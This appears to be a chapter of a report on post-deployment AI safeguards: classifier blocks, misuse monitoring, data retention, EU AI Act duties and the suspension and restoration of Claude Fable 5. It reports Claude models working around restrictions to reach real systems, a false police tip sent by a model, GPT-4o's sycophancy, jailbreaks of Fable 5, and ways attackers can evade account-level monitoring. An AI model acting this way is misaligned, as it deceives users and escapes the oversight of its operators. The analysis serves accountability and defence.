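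AI developers objected to a different part of the original design. When someone asked for help building a leading AI model, the system would deliberately make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic changed the policy within two days, and these requests now lead to a visible block or fallback.

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible filters as frustrating but acceptable and the hidden one as the damaging part. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, calls the visible safeguards "overeager" and says they prioritize catching harmful requests over precision.

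Users can work around a visible block by choosing another model. With a hidden block, a researcher who got poor code from Fable 5 couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Benchmark results on the same subject would have been ambiguous for the same reason.

The Batch objects even to the visible version, comparing the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers whose models pose similar risks with weaker safeguards. The block also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive matters.

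### How the blocks changed

Anthropic has since narrowed most of the blocks.

| Date or version | Change | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Blocks on AI development become visible | Users learn when a block occurs |
| 1 July | Retrained cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
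| Fable 5.1 | Users may search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | Further narrowing | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Biology had the broadest block at first. In earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three with a plant-disease specialist. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests the model can make up for missing expertise.

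The same knowledge is often useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology in Fable 5 because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

For the August update, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and asked experts to comment on it. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. After the update, Fable 5 could explain lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to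 an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

The 85% reduction therefore did little to help professional researchers. The many refusals LatchBio encountered came from Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released after the update. Anthropic says the model isn't yet suitable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because a policy change now lets users look for software flaws. The earlier classifier was supposed to block those requests as ambiguous. The change helps defenders, but the 60% drop doesn't mean the classifier became 60% better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Fable 5.1 still redirected requests for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a client's systems), exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs.

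Pogorelec reports that blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, by about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology. If the reductions compound, biology blocks are now about 91% less common than at launch (1 − 0.15 × 0.6), and cybersecurity blocks are about 84% less common than before Fable 5.1 (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Both results are rough because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways. The cybersecurity figure also starts from the stricter July classifier, so the improvement since launch is probably smaller.

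A classifier that misses more attacks also blocks less, so fewer blocks don't show whether safety has stayed the same. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organizations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

### OpenAI and Google

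Like Fable 5.1, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviews code for flaws but doesn't write exploits. Both companies give wider access in cybersecurity and biology only to vetted users.

The companies' published tests are hard to compare. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra covers only the model's own refusals, while Anthropic's main launch results also cover the classifiers. Astra's lower figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's complete product is easier to misuse.

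Google DeepMind's safety framework covers the same fields, but it leaves open how much protection should come from refusals, classifiers or limits on access. A hospital comparing vendors can't tell from these policies which toxicology questions each product will answer.

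## Monitoring use after release

Classifiers check each request when it arrives, but they miss some harmful ones. Other problems, such as an assistant slowly becoming less accurate or a thief using an employee's account, don't show up in any single request. Developers and customers can find these only by watching how people use the product over time. Detecting some kinds of misuse also requires keeping a record of what users typed. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a vendor keep such records, and in 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and many of its business customers.

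### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues, whose report NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, sort monitoring into six categories. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Applied to a bank's AI assistant, the categories might look like this:

| Category | Question | Example at a bank | A known difficulty |
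|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong answers about fees become more common | Detecting drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Answers slow down when a data center fails | Keeping logs across many connected systems |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Staff approve its drafts without reading them | Capturing how people and the AI influence each other |
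| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A thief uses an employee's login to write malware | Identifying deceptive behavior |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | It gives advice that only a licensed adviser may give | Working out which rules apply |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Many banks' assistants discourage the same group of borrowers | Defining measures of benefit |

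The categories overlap. An agent that breaks into a database its user never mentioned has a functionality problem and a security problem.

Some gaps affect all six. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and one workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others didn't know what to do when they found something odd. Information is also scattered. A developer doesn't know how people use its model inside a customer's product unless the customer monitors that use and reports it, which privacy law or a contract may forbid. Employers can't see what staff do with AI on personal accounts. Human reviewers can't keep up with live traffic, and vendors add features faster than customers can arrange to monitor them.

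Falling accuracy is harder to notice than an outage, and a customer that wants to catch it early has to pay for a lot of checking. Suppose a bank's staff check 100 of the assistant's answers each week and normally find two errors. If the error rate doubles, they will find about four, but they would find four or more in about one week out of seven even at the old rate. If they checked 1,000 answers a week, the doubled rate would produce about 40 errors, and the old rate would produce that many less than once in 10,000 weeks.

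### Misuse spread over many sessions

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help page, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request until the model answers one. Espionage and data extortion can also consist of many small tasks. A script that lists, compresses or uploads a server's files is ordinary work, but an account that asks for all three, for the servers of five different companies, may be stealing data.

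Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials across sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations. A stolen login is hard to spot because each request the thief makes can look normal.

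A monitor can better identify malicious accounts by linking each account's sessions. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is twice as likely as an ordinary one to produce a suspicious-looking session. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999 and double with each suspicious session, so after n such sessions the probability that it is malicious is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 9,999).

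| Linked suspicious sessions | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99% |

No developer could justify acting on one such session. After fifteen such sessions, the account is probably malicious, though nearly one in four accounts with that record would still be innocent. With the much more accurate classifier in the earlier example, it took only three flags to reach a 60% probability that an account was malicious.

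This calculation assumes that the monitor can link the sessions to each other. An attacker who uses fifteen accounts once each leaves every account at 0.02%, unless something else connects them. The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent for a given type of account, so one suspicious session doesn't make the next more likely. This assumption fails for security staff, whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers classifiers.

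The base rate matters too. If only one account in 100,000 were malicious, fifteen suspicious sessions would give a probability of 25%.

Finally, the table counts only suspicious sessions. Suppose 20% of a malicious account's sessions look suspicious, compared with 10% of an ordinary account's. If 15 of an account's 100 sessions look suspicious, the probability that it is malicious is only about 0.015%, because each of the other 85 sessions is weak evidence that the account is ordinary.

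A developer could keep a running score like this without storing anyone's words. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it has agreed not to store a customer's text. But a score reflects only what the classifier detected at the time. If each of the three file-handling scripts looked harmless, their total score wouldn't reveal the theft, but software that could analyze the stored requests together might.

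### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the vendor does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Anthropic had offered it to approved business customers, but on 9 June 2026 it made an exception for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. It began requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs on every platform that offers these models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

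By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged material for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

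Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified ARC-AGI reasoning tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic, so a rule meant to improve safety also left the public with less independent evidence about the model.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the security argument, but many, especially in regulated industries, had two practical problems. When a bank lets another vendor hold its data, it has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Rules also limit who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't have the clearance that the firms' own staff have.

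Anthropic warned in its August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if rivals didn't adopt the same rule. OpenAI didn't adopt it, and on 19 August previewed a way to monitor its most advanced models without keeping business customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. OpenAI's preview added to the pressure on Anthropic but can't have prompted the alternative, because Anthropic had been working on the design with customers for months.

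### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still relies on stored conversations, but the customer keeps them. If a bank uses a Fable model under this scheme, the prompts and answers go into a cloud storage account that the bank controls and encrypts with its own keys. Software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team retrieves the case and looks up the conversations in the bank's own records.

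| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option on |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic, together with Google on Google's cloud | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
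| Who reviews flags | Approved staff at Anthropic | The customer's staff |

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

More than 100 companies advised on the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes them as "a self-selected group of large buyers". The scheme suits them because they already have security teams that investigate alerts around the clock. A small law firm with the same duty of confidentiality may have nobody to investigate them.

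Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic had deployed the scheme to its first customers, and a day later Pogorelec described it as a public beta. It covered Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and the version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft Foundry, which was part of the September plan, was still to be added.

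While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Classifiers still checked each request, but Anthropic had no stored text to search for patterns. Monitoring of these companies was therefore weaker in the autumn than the June rule had required. Anthropic evidently considered the risk acceptable for a few months with customers it had approved, which suggests the rule was never equally necessary for every customer.

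### How the new scheme could fail

The scheme depends on the customer acting on an alert. A bank has good reasons to stop a thief using its account, but a front company set up to run cyberattacks would ignore alerts about its own attacks. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the scheme to eligible organizations, and its classifiers can still block individual requests. But eligibility checks won't catch a legitimate company whose own managers are misusing the model. Someone who breaks into a customer's cloud account might also be able to delete the logs.

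Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is. Help Net Security points out that the length matters because an attacker can space out suspicious activity. If the window were 30 days and the attacker had one suspicious session every ten days, the window would contain three at a time. In the example above, three sessions give a probability of only 0.08%. Anthropic also hasn't explained why it chose 30 days for storage, arguing only that detection requires storage "for a meaningful period of time".

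It is unclear how long the data will be stored. The Stack reports that customers will keep it under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement remains and only the storage location changes.

Separate storage could also hide an attacker who works through several companies. If someone uses logins stolen from three firms to run five suspicious sessions at each, every firm's log contains only five of the fifteen, far too few to trigger an alarm in the earlier example. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether its software can combine evidence from different customers. That would require at least some information to leave each customer's account, which many customers wanted to prevent.

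Even when a customer stores its own conversations, other companies' systems may read them. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, and the customer has to trust whoever wrote and runs that software. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for an alert. Neither had addressed whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, but OpenAI said this didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never had their data. Customers that now store their conversations for monitoring lose some of that protection.

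### OpenAI's and Google's terms

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can choose zero retention. With Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August, automated software compares these customers' requests over time while the text stays in storage the customers control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version in which OpenAI stores the text and the customer controls the keys.

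The two companies' designs are similar except in what happens after an alert. OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, not the conversation. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing more information. This lets OpenAI stop a customer that ignores the alerts it receives. But OpenAI may act without having read what the customer's staff wrote, so the appeal process has to work quickly.

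OpenAI's promise of zero retention has exceptions. After written notice, the company can withdraw zero retention on a model for a particular customer and keep that customer's text, encrypted, on its own systems. Its staff won't read the text unless the law requires it. OpenAI can also keep flagged content and have people review it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Images that may show child sexual abuse always go to manual review, because US law requires companies to report them.

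Google has different terms for different models on its cloud:

| Model | What Google may store | Who may read flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google models | Prompts, if classifiers detect suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Google staff |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Google staff, for customers on the standard online terms |
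| Claude Mythos and Fable; OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses for up to 30 days | Google staff |

Customers with a negotiated contract, called a Master Agreement, are exempt by default from the logging in the first row and the human review in the second. Customers can't encrypt any of these logs with their own keys, although the ability to do so was one of the banks' main demands of Anthropic. Google's terms also require users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share the stored data with Anthropic. But under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Google Cloud, the data stays in Google's environment, so customers need to confirm which terms govern their projects.

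Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* shows how much a customer may have to do to ensure that no data is kept. A company with OpenAI's approval for zero retention needs a new approval to use the same models through Google. Google keeps logs for up to three days for answers that draw on Google Search and 30 days for those that use Google Maps, and customers can't turn this off while using those features. Google's own models also cache customer data for up to 24 hours unless the customer disables caching.

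### When the developer's own models misbehave

Monitoring customers' use doesn't cover what models do during the developer's own tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

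In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. Fortune and The Business Times reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

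The delay in noticing the tip is more worrying than the tip itself. Anthropic was running its own model and didn't need a customer's permission to read the records, yet it didn't notice for weeks that the model had contacted the police. The police had little chance of working out what had happened, because a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, far below the level at which Anthropic's 30-day rule applies. A model needs little ability to fill in a web form, so monitoring only the most capable models will miss incidents of this kind.

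Slow detection also delays any legal report. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents runs from the day a developer discovers one, so a company that monitors poorly can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. A spam tip would hardly count as a critical incident, but the same delay could occur with a more serious one.

### What public incident records show

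The main public evidence of failures in AI products already in use comes from the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-edited collection of news and other reports. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) narrowed the database's 1,365 records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They removed scams, impersonation and other malicious misuse, so their results don't show how well companies catch attackers. They used automated keyword searches to look for evidence of the steps called for by the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

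Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act describes, which means continuing to collect evidence on a product after its sale. Only 24 incidents, or 5%, came to light through a company's internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits exposed the rest. Companies suspended, recalled or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, mostly after the harm had become public.

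The evidence is too weak to call the 77.1% "non-compliant", as Mumtaz and colleagues do. A news story about a chatbot's bad advice will rarely mention the maker's monitoring program, even if one exists. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect when the incidents happened, and the sample includes incidents outside the EU. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for public evidence and did not make legal judgments. They also leave checking the automated coding against experts' decisions to future work.

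The database probably misses many failures that companies found and fixed quietly. Suppose companies find 900 of 1,000 failures through internal monitoring, and outsiders find the other 100. If 1% of the failures found by companies and all of those found by outsiders become public, the public record would contain nine failures found by companies and 100 found by outsiders. Outsiders would appear to find 92% of failures, although they find only 10%.

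In its most striking comparison, the study rates 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. But some of the difference follows from the definition, because the researchers counted how an incident came to light as one sign of compliance. The numbers are also small, at about 21 of 24 incidents and 24 of 456. The study does show that the public can rarely see whether monitoring existed, and better incident reporting could change that.

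### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require some of this evidence for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

Under Article 72, the provider must plan and run a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risk. It must actively collect and analyze data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers, and check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 73, it must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report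 after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, and then to the authority.

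These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It doesn't affect the incident deadlines described earlier for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

A provider may find it hard to monitor a system that another company deploys. Suppose a software company builds a credit-scoring product on a Claude model and sells it to a bank. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to monitor it, but under a scheme like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the conversations may be stored in the bank's cloud account. The two companies will need a contract specifying which records the bank passes on.

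The Act also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. A bank that stores its conversations for only 30 days would need to keep a separate record for longer. That record has to cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system, which may be much less than the full text of every conversation.

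## Suspending, repairing and restoring a released model

When monitoring reveals a fault in a released model, the developer's main options are to adjust a safeguard, limit a feature, go back to an older version or suspend access. All four need some preparation and usually cause problems for customers who did nothing wrong.

| Response | What the developer needs in advance | What it costs customers |
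|---|---|---|
| Adjust a safeguard | Instructions or classifiers that it can change without retraining the model, and tests for the change | More blocked requests, or answers that differ from last week's |
| Limit a feature | A separate switch for each tool or ability | Products built on that feature stop working |
| Return to an older version | A stored copy of the old version and enough computers to run it | Lost improvements, and instructions that may suit only the newer version |
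| Suspend access | A way to tell affected users from others, and another model to offer them | All work that depends on the model stops |

Going back to an older version doesn't help if that version has the same fault, and a new model may have no older version. Another option, listed in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, is to limit access to users who have verified their identity. That requires a verification system that already works, as Anthropic learned in June 2026.

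### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about constant flattery. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company was concerned about the effect on users' mental health, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

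Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because switching faster could have caused new faults.

OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. A small share of users had also tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

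The trial with users was a poor test of whether the model pleased people too much, and more participants would not have fixed this. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would tend to do well in it.

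Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block a launch over problems with behavior, such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to list their known limitations. Businesses need these notices because OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. If a company's assistant starts agreeing with every customer complaint, the company needs to know whether the vendor changed the model that week.

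This repair was fairly easy because OpenAI still had the previous version, nobody had relied on the new one for more than a few days, and the company could act without anyone else's permission.

### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

Claude Fable 5 was harder to repair because it had no earlier version to go back to and Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also bypassed the safeguards.

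At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. The department used its powers over exports, which under US law can include giving technology to a foreigner inside the country. The government had never before used them to restrict an AI model.

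The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards. The government could check a short list of American organizations, while Fable 5's safeguards had to work against anyone who opened an account.

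The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got the model back a little later. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

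### The arguments over the order

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders know the government's case mainly from press reports and analysts. The administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* explains that Amazon's report convinced officials that someone would soon jailbreak Fable 5 to get at its Mythos-level abilities, which worried them more than the flaws in the report. Anthropic itself had warned of the damage such abilities could do in the wrong hands. CNAS adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

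This fear had some basis. CNAS, citing Anthropic's system card, says the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but skilled testers were making progress. Officials who wait for proof of serious harm may also act too late, because nobody can take back an exploit once an attacker has it.

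But the order was badly designed for that danger because it sorted users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether someone is an attacker. If Anthropic could have followed it literally, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at a US bank lost access.

Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could do the same things without one. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of such a finding. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all releases of leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

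More than a hundred security and technology executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter on Sunday, 14 June. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort, according to SC Media. The signatories wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak had only allowed secure code review, which they didn't regard as an offensive ability. They also said that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, while attackers had alternatives. Some signatories had an interest in the outcome, including executives at Google, which was a Glasswing partner.

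The letter's claim that these models aren't uniquely good seems to conflict with Anthropic's own publicity. On the day the controls ended, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". Both claims could be true if Mythos 5's advantage shows up mainly on hard targets, since the flaws in Amazon's report were apparently easy ones.

Some people who welcomed the end of the controls still criticized how the government made its decisions. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) feared that developers would stop volunteering for government tests if a result they considered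 wrong could shut down a product.

As the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own testing. It could not easily refuse because it had just spent more than two weeks without its best product.

### How serious the bypass was

Tests of weaker models are the best evidence that the bypass was minor. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit. People can download Kimi models and run them on their own computers, so suspending Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from anyone.

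These tests show that the results in Amazon's report were not unusual. They don't show whether the same technique could have elicited something more dangerous from Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the company ran the comparison itself and badly wanted the controls lifted. A serious misstatement is less likely because Anthropic worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

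Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which allows for almost ten successes in 1,000 attempts. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean at most one. Both figures apply only to this one known technique. A developer can train a classifier on many examples of a known attack, so this one may do worse against a new method or a clever variation.

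A later outside test, run in July by the nonprofit FAR.AI, is more informative on that point. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to break them, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the test can't show how well the June version would have done.

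The repair caused more false positives for ordinary users, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions in biology. The classifier gave little protection, since anyone it stopped could have asked Kimi or GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws. Anthropic later decided to let users of Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, the same general kind of work that had led to the suspension. This suggests that the July classifier did more to satisfy the government than to reduce risk.

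### A severity score for jailbreaks

In June the government and Anthropic had no common scale on which to compare their views of the bypass. Anthropic published a draft of one in early July, after consulting its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures:

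- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
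- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

The four scores are then added, and the highest totals count as critical, SecurityBrief UK reports. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

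Two invented cases show how this works.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free tools do the same | Very high, because it speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Low, one type of flaw | High, many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | High, works on the first try | Low, takes skill and many retries |
| Discoverability | High, posted on a public forum | None, known to one trusted researcher |
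| Result | CJS-0 | A middling total, which reviewers may raise |

Case A would probably get more press coverage because any journalist could try it, but the scale correctly rates it as harmless. Case B is much more dangerous, but its total is lower than it would otherwise be because the technique is secret and hard to use. If someone published an easy version, both of those scores would rise without any change in the model. Adding the scores is questionable because a public technique with a small gain could get the same total as a secret one with a very large gain. Under the draft, reviewers have to notice this and raise the secret technique's level themselves.

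A jailbreak's level can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

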